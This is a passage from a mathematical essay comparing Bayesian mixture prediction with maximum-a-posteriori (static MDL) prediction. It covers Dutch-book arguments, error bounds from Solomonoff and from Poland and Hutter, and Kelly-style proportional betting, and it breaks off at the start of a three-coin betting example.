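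Under the MAP rule, the inspection is worth nothing. Under the leading hypothesis, the inspector is certain to find the house safe, and the homeowner will then go without insurance as planned.

The same holds for any test whose result ĥ predicts with probability 1. If that result occurs, ĥ keeps its lead, because the product of its prior weight and the probability it gives the data stays the same and no rival's product can rise. Its other forecasts don't change either, so the predictor takes the same action as before, and under ĥ the test can't make any difference. If the inspector turns up uninvited and finds a fault, the predictor drops ĥ and insures. The MAP rule can therefore use this kind of evidence when it is free, but it never pays for it. This is awkward for a learning rule, because the tests it won't pay for include the ones that could reveal its main error.

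In the standard theory, by contrast, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this and finds an early version of the argument in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved that free information is beneficial in expectation, in a note published posthumously as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Someone who has seen a free result can still take the action they would have taken without it, so the option of using the result can only help.

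This reasoning assumes that, after seeing the result, the agent will judge actions by its present beliefs conditioned on that result. An agent using the mixture does this automatically. An agent using the MAP rule may instead switch to another hypothesis, and evidence can then have negative value for it.

### A sure loss over two bits

Three hypotheses about a bent coin, Fair, High and Low, give each toss a probability of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively of being a 1, independently of the other tosses. After one toss, their new weights are proportional to the products in the last two columns.

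| Hypothesis | Chance of a 1 | Weight | Product after a 1 | Product after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.035 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Fair is the most probable hypothesis before the toss, but High becomes the most probable after a 1, and Low after a 0.

A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 1 if the second bit is 1, with a full refund if the first bit is 0. Under the MAP rule, the ticket's price is 0.5 before the first toss, using Fair, and 0.9 after a 1, using High. The mixture gives two 1s in a row a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.386, and a 1 on the first toss a probability of 0.54. The ticket's price under the mixture is therefore 0.386 / 0.54, or about 0.715, both before the first toss and after a 1.

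Assume that the MAP bettor will buy or sell any ticket at the price the rule gives. The bookmaker needs three trades.

| What the bettor does | Gain if first bit is 0 | Gain if first bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket for 0.5 | 0 (refund) | +0.5 |
| Pays 0.2 for a side bet that returns 0.4 if the first bit is 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Buys the ticket back for 0.9 after a 1 | no trade | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

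The second bit doesn't matter, because by then the bettor has bought the ticket back and owes nothing on it. The bettor loses 0.2 in every case, even though each trade was fair according to the hypothesis the bettor was using at the time. The bookmaker only needs to know the bettor's rule and can do this without knowing anything about the coin.

In this example the bookmaker can do better without the side bet. The price of a ticket on a 1 on the second toss, given a 0 on the first, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the first toss comes up 0. If the bookmaker also sells the bettor that ticket for 0.5 and buys it back for 0.1 after a 0, the bettor loses 0.4 on one ticket or the other.

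The mixture avoids the trap because its price in advance, M(11) / M(1), is by definition the price it will charge after a 1. If the hypotheses are all deterministic, the MAP bettor also avoids a sure loss, but only in a limited sense. All its prices are then 0 or 1, and they are correct if ĥ is true, so there is always one sequence on which it breaks even. But it will pay 1 for a ticket that can never return more than 1, so it can't come out ahead on any trade. (How such a bettor fares with a bankroll over many rounds is a separate question.)

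With the same coin, evidence can have negative value for a bettor who uses the MAP rule. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the second bit is 1. Before the first toss, the MAP bettor values the ticket at 0.5 and declines it. If the bettor can see the first bit before deciding, they will buy the ticket after a 1. If Fair is true, they will buy it half the time and lose 0.1 on average when they do. A MAP bettor who foresaw the switch would therefore pay up to 0.05 to avoid seeing the first bit. A bettor who uses the mixture also declines at first, but expects to gain 0.062 from seeing the bit.

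### Van Fraassen's die and Douven's replies

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the bettor considers each one fair. The best-known relative of the example above is a Dutch book argument from the philosophy of science, due to David Lewis. Van Fraassen (1989) used it in *Laws and Symmetry* against giving a hypothesis extra credence, beyond what Bayes' rule gives it, for being the best explanation of the evidence.

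His example is a die with ten possible biases, equally weighted at the start, which give an ace a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After four aces in a row, Bayes' rule gives a fifth ace a probability of 0.87. Peter follows a rule that gives a bonus to the best explanation, which here is the hypothesis that the die always lands on an ace. The bonus raises his probability for a fifth ace to 0.9.

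Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices they both consider fair.

| Bet | Pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| I | $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth isn't | $325.05 |
| II | $1,300 if the first four tosses aren't all aces | $970.67 |
| III | $300 if the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72 in total. If the first four tosses aren't all aces, he collects $1,300 from bet II. If they are, he collects $300 from bet III, and the friend buys back bet I for $1,000, which is fair now that Peter gives a non-ace a probability of 0.1. Either way, he receives $1,300 and loses $71.72. By his original beliefs, bet I should have been worth about $1,283 after four aces, about $283 more than he sells it for. His sure loss is that shortfall times the original probability of four aces. The MAP bettor's loss of 0.2 is likewise the price jump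 of 0.4 times a probability of 0.5.

The MAP rule is more extreme than Peter's policy, which tilts the weights towards one hypothesis but still averages over all ten. The MAP rule uses only the most probable hypothesis. After four aces, that is the always-ace hypothesis, with a weight of only 39.5 per cent, so the MAP rule gives a fifth ace probability 1. If Peter had done the same, the friend could have taken bet I back for nothing. Peter would then have lost the $325.05 he paid for it whatever happened, and bets II and III would have been unnecessary.

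Van Fraassen also uses a penalty that Bruno de Finetti devised, the square of the probability one gave to whatever didn't happen. By Peter's original beliefs, the expected penalty is 0.1131 for announcing 0.87, 0.114 for announcing 0.9, and 0.13 for announcing 1, as the MAP rule does.

Igor Douven has defended versions of the bonus rule for more than twenty years. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, sets out Douven's rule and answers Douven's replies to van Fraassen. In Douven's version, one multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave the evidence, adds a fixed bonus c to the best explanation, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Pettigrew's example is an urn with three balls, either two violet and one green or the reverse, with equal prior weights. After one violet draw, Bayes' rule gives the mostly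 violet urn a probability of 2/3, and the bonus rule gives it (2 + 6c) / (3 + 6c). With c = 1 this is 8/9, and with c = 10 it is about 0.98. A very large bonus puts almost all the credence on one hypothesis, so if "best" meant "most probable", the result would be close to the MAP rule.

One of Douven's replies is that losing money can't show that a way of forming beliefs is wrong, because that would require a flaw in the beliefs themselves. Even if this reply works for the bonus rule, it does little to defend the MAP rule. The MAP rule leaves the posterior weights unchanged and determines only how the predictor acts, so bad results from acting are evidence against it.

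He also points out that one could change the prior in advance so that ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same posteriors as the bonus rule, which would leave no mismatch to exploit. Pettigrew answers that changing the prior without new evidence itself exposes one to a sure loss. The new prior also conflicts with the known chances. In the urn example, a violet draw from the mostly violet urn and a green draw from the mostly green urn each have a chance of 2/3, and the new prior can't match both.

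The MAP bettor can be repaired in a similar way. Its one-bit forecasts are 0.5 for the first bit, then 0.9 after a 1 or 0.1 after a 0. Multiplied together, these forecasts form a probability measure. A bettor who used it to price every ticket would have charged 0.9 for the conditional ticket from the start, which avoids the sure loss. A MAP bettor who only ever bets on the next bit is also safe, because the sure loss depends on bets that span more than one bit. But the repaired bettor no longer acts as if ĥ were true. It prices tickets as if the second toss tended to match the first, even though the tosses are independent under all three hypotheses.

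The strongest reply seems to be that a sure loss is only one defect, and a rule might make up for it elsewhere. Pettigrew agrees that exposure to a sure loss doesn't by itself make a rule irrational, since few people ever meet the bookmaker who could exploit it. His answer relies on Peter M. Brown's 1976 theorem, which generalizes Good's. For each possible piece of evidence, choosing by the Bayesian posterior gives the action with the highest expected utility given that evidence. No other way of choosing has higher expected utility under the prior, either for a single piece of evidence or for the whole plan, summed over all possible evidence. Pettigrew extends this to a lifetime of decisions, assuming that the evidence at each time determines which decision one faces.

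The theorem also covers the MAP rule, whose actions are among the alternatives. Anyone who accepts the prior weights must expect the mixture's action to be at least as good as the MAP rule's in every decision, and better unless the two actions tie under the mixture. The argument does not apply to someone who thinks the weights are badly wrong.

Douven argues that the bonus rule has a compensating advantage in speed. He simulated 500 draws from an urn of ten balls, 1,000 times for each possible mix of colours, and recorded when each rule's credence in the true mix first passed 0.9. This was most likely to happen at an earlier draw under the bonus rule than under Bayes' rule. Pettigrew replies with a rule that waits for ten draws, then permanently gives credence 1 to the mix that matches the results. By Douven's measure, this rule beats both of the others. So does a variant that picks a mix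 one violet ball away from the observed count, because in the runs where that mix is the true one, the variant reaches credence 1 in it at the tenth draw.

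## How many errors each rule makes when one hypothesis is true

We can also compare the two rules without trusting the prior weights. We assume only that some hypothesis on the list is true, with a prior weight w that is above zero but may be tiny, and count the errors each rule makes over the whole infinite sequence.

### Counting errors with deterministic hypotheses

Suppose first that every hypothesis is deterministic, that the predictor must guess each bit before seeing it, and that all errors are equally bad. Acting on the mixture then means taking a weighted majority vote among the hypotheses consistent with the bits seen so far.

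The vote makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. To prove this, let W be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have survived so far, without rescaling. W starts at 1 or less. Whenever the vote is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of W, and the new bit rules out all of them. Each error therefore cuts W at least in half, so after k errors W is at most 2^−k. The true hypothesis always survives, so W never falls below its prior weight w. Hence w ≤ 2^−k, so k ≤ log₂(1/w). Researchers in online learning call the equal-weight version the halving algorithm.

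The MAP rule makes at most 1/w − 1 errors, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Each error rules out the hypothesis the rule was following, but perhaps no other. The rule follows a false hypothesis only if its weight is at least w, because otherwise the true one would rank higher. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. One of these is the true one, so at most 1/w − 1 are false.

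For w = 2^−20, the weight of a 20-bit program, the two bounds are 20 and 1,048,575. For a 100-bit program, they are 100 and about 10^30. Neither predictor has to be given w.

These are worst cases, and on some lists the rules do about equally well. Suppose there are 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, each predicting a different 20-bit string followed by 0s. Each of the first 20 bits rules out half the remaining hypotheses, so neither rule can make more than 20 errors. If the true hypothesis has the largest weight, with no ties, the MAP rule never errs, while the vote may err several times. But the MAP rule can make at most log₂(1/w) fewer errors than the vote, and it can make up to 1/w − 1 more.

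### A list of 1,024 hypotheses

The gap between the bounds reflects a real difference in how many errors the rules can make. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, and hypothesis i predicts a 1 at step i and 0s everywhere else. Suppose also that the last hypothesis is true and that ties go to the lowest-numbered hypothesis.

At step 1 the MAP rule follows hypothesis 1 and predicts a 1. The bit is 0, which rules out only hypothesis 1. At step 2 the rule follows hypothesis 2, predicts a 1 and is wrong again. This continues until only hypothesis 1,024 is left, after 1,023 errors, which is exactly 1/w − 1.

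The vote predicts 0 at step 1 because 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses do. It keeps predicting 0 correctly until step 1,023, when the two remaining hypotheses disagree. The vote may get that bit wrong, but it makes no errors after that.

The table shows what happens if another hypothesis on the list is true.

| True hypothesis | Errors, MAP rule | Errors, vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 512 | 511 | 1 |
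| 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Average over all 1,024 | 511.5 | about 1 |

The number of errors depends heavily on the tie rule. If ties went to the highest number, the MAP rule would follow hypothesis 1,024 from the start and make at most one error on any of these sequences. However, nothing in the MAP rule favors that order. Slight differences in we
ights have the same effect as a tie rule, and small numbers tend to have shorter descriptions than large ones, so a prior based on description length would tend to put low-numbered hypotheses first, which leads to more errors.

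The example has the same structure as Hutter's machine. If the whole list were merged into one hypothesis, the MAP rule would make the same forecasts as the mixture.

### Solomonoff's theorem for random sources

When the source is random, even someone who knows the true hypothesis μ gets some bits wrong, so the number of wrong bits is a poor measure of learning. A better measure compares the forecast with the true probabilities. The squared error at each step is the squared difference between the forecast probability and μ's probability, summed over the two possible next bits. The total expected squared error is the sum of these errors over all steps, averaged over the sequences that μ generates.

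Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, for the mixture, this total is finite:

Σ E Σ (μ(b | x) − M(b | x))² ≤ ln(1/w).

The outer sum runs over all steps, the inner sum runs over the two possible bits, and E is the average under μ. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state the theorem for any list of hypotheses that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided the true one is on it. The proof has three steps.

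1. For any two forecasts, the squared error is at most the relative entropy, Σ μ(b | x) · ln(μ(b | x) / M(b | x)). This is the extra log loss, measured in natural logarithms, that a predictor expects to suffer from using M when μ is true.
2. The relative entropies add up neatly over time. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and multiplying the one-step probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. After n steps, the expected total is therefore E ln(μ(x) / M(x)), where x is the string of the first n bits.
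3. M(x) is a sum that includes the term w · μ(x), so μ(x) / M(x) is at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This holds for every n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

For w = 2^−20, the total is at most 13.9. The theorem gives a separate guarantee for each hypothesis that might be true, and the guarantee is weaker for hypotheses with less weight. The true hypothesis doesn't have to be drawn according to the prior weights.

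This sum can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The theorem also implies that the expected number of steps at which the forecast is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w) / ε². For w = 2^−20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,390 steps, and the chance of more than 100 times that many is below 1 per cent. These steps can come at any time, so the theorem doesn't give a step after which the forecasts are reliable.

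### Three ways to predict with MDL

Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* distinguishes three possible forecasts for a predictor that selects a single hypothesis.

Static MDL is the MAP rule in the form used so far, which forecasts with ĥ(b | x).

Dynamic MDL searches the hypotheses again for each possible next bit. Let r(x) be the largest value of w(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses h. Dynamic MDL gives bit b the value r(xb) / r(x), and the maximum may come from a different hypothesis in each term. Prediction by the shortest program alone has the same form, with deterministic programs as the hypotheses.

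Hybrid MDL also searches for the best hypothesis separately for each possible next bit b, but then leaves the weights out of the prediction. It divides the probability that the best hypothesis for xb gives to xb by the probability that the best hypothesis for x gives to x.

The three bent-coin hypotheses from the bookmaker example show the difference. Fair, High and Low have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 to a 1. These are the forecasts before the first toss.

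| Method | Value for 1 | Value for 0 | Probability of 1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Static MDL | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic MDL | 0.315 / 0.4 = 0.79 | 0.225 / 0.4 = 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid MDL | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The dynamic and hybrid values add up to more than 1 because High is the best hypothesis after a 1 and Low after a 0.

Static MDL is by far the most common rule in practice. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that network alone approximates it. Dynamic MDL needs almost as much computation as the mixture.

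Only hybrid MDL needs the chosen hypothesis to stabilise, meaning that from some point on the predictor always selects the same one. Poland and Hutter illustrate the problem with two hypotheses. One, with a weight of 2/3, is a fair coin. The other, with a weight of 1/3, makes the first bit certain to be 1 and every later bit a fair toss. If the first bit is 1, each hypothesis's weight times the probability it gives that bit is 1/3, and the two products stay equal as more bits arrive. Both hypotheses give the next bit a probability of 1/2, so static and dynamic MDL forecast 1/2 whichever one the predictor picks. But the second hypothesis gives the whole string twice the probability that the first does, so if the predictor alternates between them, the hybrid value for the next bit alternates between 1/4 and 1.

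### The price of selecting one hypothesis

Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected squared error is finite for both static and dynamic MDL, whether or not the chosen hypothesis stabilises. Their bounds are much larger than Solomonoff's bound for the mixture.

| Predictor | Bound on total squared error | For w = 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1 million |
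| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |

The proof for static MDL shows that its forecasts stay close to the dynamic ones, and this step adds to the constant. The constant of 21 is therefore not evidence that static forecasts are worse.

The term 1/w comes from rescaling. Most of the proof for dynamic MDL resembles Solomonoff's. The maximum that defines r(x) is taken over hypotheses that include the true one, so r(x) is at least w · μ(x), and this part again contributes at most ln(1/w). But M(x0) + M(x1) never exceeds M(x), whereas r(x0) + r(x1) can exceed r(x), because different hypotheses may attain the maximum for x0 and x1. When it does, rescaling lowers the forecast for the bit that occurs.

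If all hypotheses are probability measures, the total of r(x) over all strings of a given length never decreases as the strings get longer. The total is at most 1 because r(x) is at most M(x), so the excesses also add up to at most 1. The loss from each excess is relative to r(x), which may be as small as w · μ(x), so the bound on the total loss includes a factor of 1/w.

The 1,024 hypotheses show that the bound can't be much smaller in general. Suppose again that the last one is true. At each of the first 1,023 steps, the best hypothesis that continues with 1 has the same weight as the best that continues with 0. Dynamic MDL therefore gives both bits a probability of 1/2, no matter how it breaks ties. The squared error is 1/2 at each step, for a total of 511.5. The mixture gives the wrong bit a probability of 1/1,024 at first and 1/2 at step 1,023, and its total error is about 1.3. Poland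 and Hutter use a close variant of this list to show that the bound for dynamic MDL can be improved only in the constant factor in front of 1/w.

Static MDL can do much worse under log loss than under squared error. Suppose the list contains a fair coin and a coin that always gives 0, each with weight 1/2, and the fair coin is true. With probability 1/2, the first bit is 0, and static MDL then selects the coin that always gives 0 and assigns probability zero to a 1 on the next toss. The expected log loss is therefore infinite, even though there are only two hypotheses and the true one started with half the weight.

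Poland and Hutter also turn their bounds into guarantees about decisions. Suppose the predictor has to choose 0 or 1 at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the choice and the next bit. Let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true hypothesis. The expected total loss for static MDL is at most

L + 2√(42 · L / w) + 42/w.

The corresponding bound for the mixture is L + 2√(L · ln(1/w)) + 2 ln(1/w). The extra loss per step goes to zero in both cases, but the bound for static MDL takes much longer to become small. Suppose that w = 2^−20 and that the person who knows the truth loses 0.25 per step on average. The mixture's bound on the extra loss falls to 0.0067 per step after about 320,000 steps, while the bound for static MDL takes a trillion steps to reach the same level. Actual performance may be far better than either bound.

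*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the results from sequences of bits to predictors that receive an input at each step and forecast a label or a real number. The hypotheses might be, for example, straight lines with rational slopes and intercepts plus random noise. Any process may generate the inputs. With error measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the bounds are again ln(1/w) for the mixture and 21/w for static MDL. These bounds apply to forecasts and don't require the predictor to identify the true parameters. This matters for neural networks, where swapping two hidden units in a layer changes the parameters but not the behavior.

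### Coins of fixed bias

The gap can appear even on a list that contains only coins of fixed bias. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, suppose that the true coin is fair and that its rivals give a 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. There are 2^N coins in total, each with a weight of 2^−N. The authors prove that the total expected squared error of static MDL, counting only the forecast for a 1, is at least

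(2^N − 5) / 84.

For N = 20 this is about 12,500, while the mixture's total is below 14.

This happens because chance makes one of the rivals look slightly better than the truth. After n tosses, the proportion of 1s typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n). If the proportion is above 1/2, some rival usually lies close to it and fits the data a little better than the fair coin does, so the MAP rule follows that rival. A rival at distance d from 1/2 remains plausible for roughly 1/d² tosses and causes a squared error of d² on each toss where the rule follows it. Its total contribution is therefore about the same however small d is, and with a million rivals the contributions add up. The mixture avoids this because nearly all of its weight is on coins extremely close to fair, so their average is extremely close to 1/2.

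These errors are much less serious than those on the list of 1,024. Poland and Hutter show that, for coins, the expected squared error after n tosses is at most about log₂(1/w) / n. With w = 2^−20 and 20,000 tosses, this is 0.001, which corresponds to a forecast error of about 0.03. The total becomes large only because 1/n shrinks so slowly, and most of it builds up extremely late. For N = 20, this takes a number of tosses with hundreds of thousands of digits. After a billion tosses, the total is still at most about 400. Poland and Hutter consider such slow convergence tolerable in practice, but they consider errors that stay large for around 1/w steps critical.

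Giving the fair coin more weight doesn't help much. The result still holds if its weight is twice that of each rival, because it depends mainly on where the false hypotheses lie and how much weight they have.

This suggests giving little weight to rivals that are very close to the truth. Poland and Hutter prove that if every coin within 2^−k of the true one has a description of at least about k bits, the total error is at most a constant times log₂(1/w), much like the mixture's. (A fixed fraction of k bits is also enough, but the constant is then larger.) One natural code that satisfies this condition writes each bias as a finite binary fraction, such as 0.1011, and uses at least as many bits as the fraction has digits. A coin that differs from a fair one only at the millionth digit then needs a description of at least a million bits, whereas in the bad example 20 bits were enough. The constant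 in the proof is very large, but in Poland and Hutter's simulations the total error was at most half of log₂(1/w).

Similar results hold when a smooth function, such as a polynomial, converts these fractions into biases. With a list of N coins, the total is at most a constant times N + log₂(1/w), so it also stays small in the common case of testing a few hypotheses against each other.

It is less clear whether the usual weights for computable hypotheses are safe. A program can specify the bias 1/2 + 2^−1,000,000 in a few dozen bits by describing the formula instead of the digits, so the condition fails. Poland and Hutter's theorem gives no useful bound for weights based on the shortest program. They conjecture a stronger version that would give a bound only slightly above log₂(1/w) for some true biases. They also construct a universal machine that gives short codes to all the coins in the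 bad example, on which the error is again exponentially large. As with Hutter's machine for deterministic programs, they leave open whether this could happen on a natural machine.

### What happens in the limit

The bounds differ greatly in how much error they allow while a rule is learning, but both rules eventually succeed if the true hypothesis is on the list. With deterministic hypotheses, each rule makes only finitely many errors. With random sources, the forecasts of the mixture and of static and dynamic MDL all converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

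The MAP rule's forecasts can converge even if it never settles on one hypothesis. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the probability of a 0 at successive steps is 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 and so on under one hypothesis, and 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, 1/32 and so on under the other. On a sequence of 1s, the two hypotheses take turns making the better forecast, by smaller and smaller margins. With suitable weights, the most probable hypothesis changes after every bit, forever. Static MDL still converges, because the probability of a 1 approaches 1 under both hypotheses. Hybrid MDL fails if the weights differ, because its value is off by the ratio of the two weights at each switch.

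They also construct a hypothesis that competes with a fair coin and whose forecasts depend on the earlier bits. With probability at least 3/4, the lead between the two keeps changing forever. But they prove that the choice eventually stops changing, with probability 1, if every hypothesis treats the bits as independent and gives each possible bit a probability that is either zero or at least some fixed positive minimum. Coins of fixed bias and deterministic hypotheses satisfy this condition.

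Even when the MAP rule's choice stabilises, it may stabilise on a false hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis, an endless run of 0s, has prior weight 1/8, and a rival with the remaining 7/8 gives a 1 at step t a probability of 2^−t. The rival's posterior weight falls at each step but always stays above that of the true hypothesis. The MAP rule therefore follows the rival forever, though its forecasts rapidly become almost perfect.

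All of these results are about the next bit, and two hypotheses can nearly agree on the next bit while disagreeing greatly about the more distant future. A fair coin and a coin with a bias of 0.501 differ by only 0.001 in the probability of a 1 on each toss. But the probability that more than 50.05 per cent of the next billion tosses will be 1s is almost 0 for the fair coin and almost 1 for the biased one. The total variation distance between two hypotheses measures this kind of disagreement. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future.

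Hutter (2009) proved in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that if the true hypothesis is on a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total variation distance between the truth and the MAP rule's current hypothesis goes to zero with probability 1. The theorem doesn't require the bits to be independent or the MAP rule to settle on one hypothesis. Blackwell and Dubins proved the corresponding result for mixtures in 1962.

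A rough argument for this has two steps. First, the chance that a false hypothesis h ever overtakes the truth is at most w(h) / w. The weights add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of all hypotheses far enough down the list is tiny, and it is almost certain that only finitely many ever take the lead. Second, for each of these, the ratio h(x) / μ(x) converges with probability 1. If it converges to zero, h eventually stays behind μ. If it converges to a positive number, it hardly changes after some point, so h and μ give almost the same probability to whatever happens from then on.

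For the bettor with the bent coin, the prices of tickets on bits far in the future therefore also approach the correct ones. As the data accumulate, the sure losses that a bookmaker can extract by exploiting a change of hypothesis shrink towards zero. But the MAP rule can still make many errors before it converges. If the list had 2^20 hypotheses instead of 1,024, the rule could make more than a million errors and still satisfy Hutter's theorem.

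This comparison depends on the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. Poland and Hutter cite a 2004 result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford showing that both Bayesian mixtures and MDL can fail badly without it. When the list includes every computable hypothesis, the assumption is only that some computable probability measure generates the data. This is a weak assumption, but it still excludes some sequences that an opponent could construct.

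## Betting a bankroll on an arbitrary sequence

We can compare two predictors on the same sequence even if no hypothesis on the list generates the data and there may be no true probabilities to check a forecast against. A convenient measure is the money each predictor would make by betting. Suppose two bettors start with equal bankrolls, and one bets according to the mixture while the other follows the MAP rule. The bits may come from anywhere, including an opponent who predicts a bettor's next bet before choosing each bit.

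### Proportional betting

In each round, a bettor can bet on either value of the next bit at even odds, so a winning stake is returned doubled and a losing stake is lost. A forecast alone doesn't determine how much to stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out an answer for a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The wire is noisy, so each report is right only with probability q.

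Staking the whole bankroll every time gives the highest expected wealth. If q is 0.9, the average after 20 games is about 127,000 times the starting money. But the gambler has money left only if all 20 reports are right, a 12 per cent chance, and one who plays indefinitely goes broke with probability 1. Kelly looked for the fixed fraction of the bankroll that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which is 2q − 1, or 0.8 here. A right report then multiplies wealth by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2, so 18 right reports out of 20 leave the gambler with about 1,570 times the starting money.

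The factors 1.8 and 0.2 are twice the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The gambler would get the same result by splitting the whole bankroll between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, because the winning part doubles and the losing part disappears. Each round therefore multiplies a proportional bettor's wealth by twice the probability the bettor gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 leaves wealth unchanged, as not betting would.

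Kelly showed that, with probability 1, this gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. The proof requires q to be the true probability. An arbitrary sequence may have no true probability, so proportional betting serves here only to turn forecasts into stakes. The proof also requires the gambler to reinvest his winnings. Kelly remarks that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting, should put the whole dollar on the best prospect.

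After n rounds, a bettor who started with 1 has

V = 2^n · p(x),

where p(x) is the product of the bettor's forecasts for the n bits that occurred. Taking base-2 logarithms gives

log₂ V = n − (total log loss in bits).

After n rounds, a bettor's log wealth in bits is n minus their log loss. Since n is the same for every bettor, one bettor's regret relative to another is how many doublings the first is behind. A bettor with a regret of 10 bits has 1/1,024 as much money as the other.

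If the payouts differ but the bookmaker takes no cut, Kelly's gambler still divides the bankroll in proportion to the probabilities and "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". The payouts affect how much each bettor ends up with, but they cancel in the ratio of two bettors' final bankrolls if both bet this way.

### The mixture as a pool of bettors

Let V_h be the wealth of a bettor who follows hypothesis h from the first round, and V_M the wealth of one who follows the mixture. M(x) is the sum of w(h) · h(x), so multiplying both sides by 2^n gives

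V_M = Σ w(h) · V_h.

The mixture's wealth is the weighted sum of the wealth that its hypotheses would have made.

In every round, the mixture bettor makes the same bets as a pool of managers who split the bankroll, one manager for each hypothesis. The manager for h starts with a share w(h), bets by h alone, and never transfers money to another manager. After the bits x, that manager holds w(h) · V_h, which as a fraction of the pool is the posterior weight w(h | x). The manager puts a fraction h(1 | x) of this holding on a 1. The fraction of the whole pool on a 1 is therefore Σ w(h | x) · h(1 | x), which is the mixture's forecast.

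No manager can have less than nothing, so the pool holds at least as much as any one manager:

V_M ≥ w(h) · V_h.

Sterkenburg proves that, under log loss, the mixture's regret relative to any hypothesis h is at most log₂(1/w(h)) on every finite sequence. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Solomonoff's theorem relies on the same inequality, but the bound here holds without averaging over sequences.

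With N equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is log₂ N. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) use it to show that, for independent observations, averaging the mixture's successive forecasting rules over T rounds gives an expected log loss on a new observation at most log₂(N) / T above that of the best hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses and 1,000 observations, the excess is at most 0.01 bits. The result holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

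The constant can still be expensive. If a hypothesis has weight 2^−20, the mixture is guaranteed only about a millionth of the money that a bettor following that hypothesis would have. That guaranteed amount is 20 rounds behind a bettor who doubles their money every round, and about 1,400 rounds behind one who gains 1 per cent a round.

The inequality also doesn't guarantee a profit. V_M is a weighted sum of the V_h, with weights that add up to at most 1, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and if every hypothesis loses money, so does the mixture. An opponent who always plays the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability can prevent it from ever winning a round. Sterkenburg adds that the mixture's forecasts may not converge to the correct bits even on a sequence where some hypothesis's forecasts do. If a hypothesis gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at step t, its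 forecasts converge but its total log loss grows without limit, so the mixture can make a bad forecast from time to time and still stay within the bound.

Including the "fair coin" hypothesis in a mixture limits losses. A bettor who follows that hypothesis never bets and always has exactly the starting money, so the mixture's bankroll can never fall below the fair coin's weight times the starting money.

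### One error with everything at stake

A proportional bettor who follows a deterministic hypothesis stakes the whole bankroll on each prediction, and the money doubles every time the prediction is correct. The first error loses all of it, so the bettor cannot recover, however good the next hypothesis is.

Error counts don't show this difference. On the earlier list of 1,024 hypotheses, hypothesis i predicts a single 1 at step i. If the last hypothesis is true, the MAP rule makes 1,023 errors, but a bettor who follows it goes broke on the first bit. Over the first 1,023 rounds, 1,023 of the mixture's managers lose their shares, while the last one doubles its share every round. The pool then holds 2^1,023 / 1,024, or 2^1,013, times the starting money.

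If hypothesis 1 is true instead, the MAP bettor never makes an error, and from the first round on has 1,024 times as much money as the mixture bettor.

Using only hypotheses that never give a bit probability 1 keeps the bettor from losing the whole bankroll, but the losses can still be enormous.

### Twenty bits and three coins

This example uses the three bent coins from the bookmaker example, but with equal weights. Fair gives a 1 a probability of 0.5, Low 0.1 and High 0.9, and ties go to Fair. The opponent knows the weights and the MAP rule, so it can work out which hypothesis leads. It plays 0 when Fair leads and 1 when Low leads.

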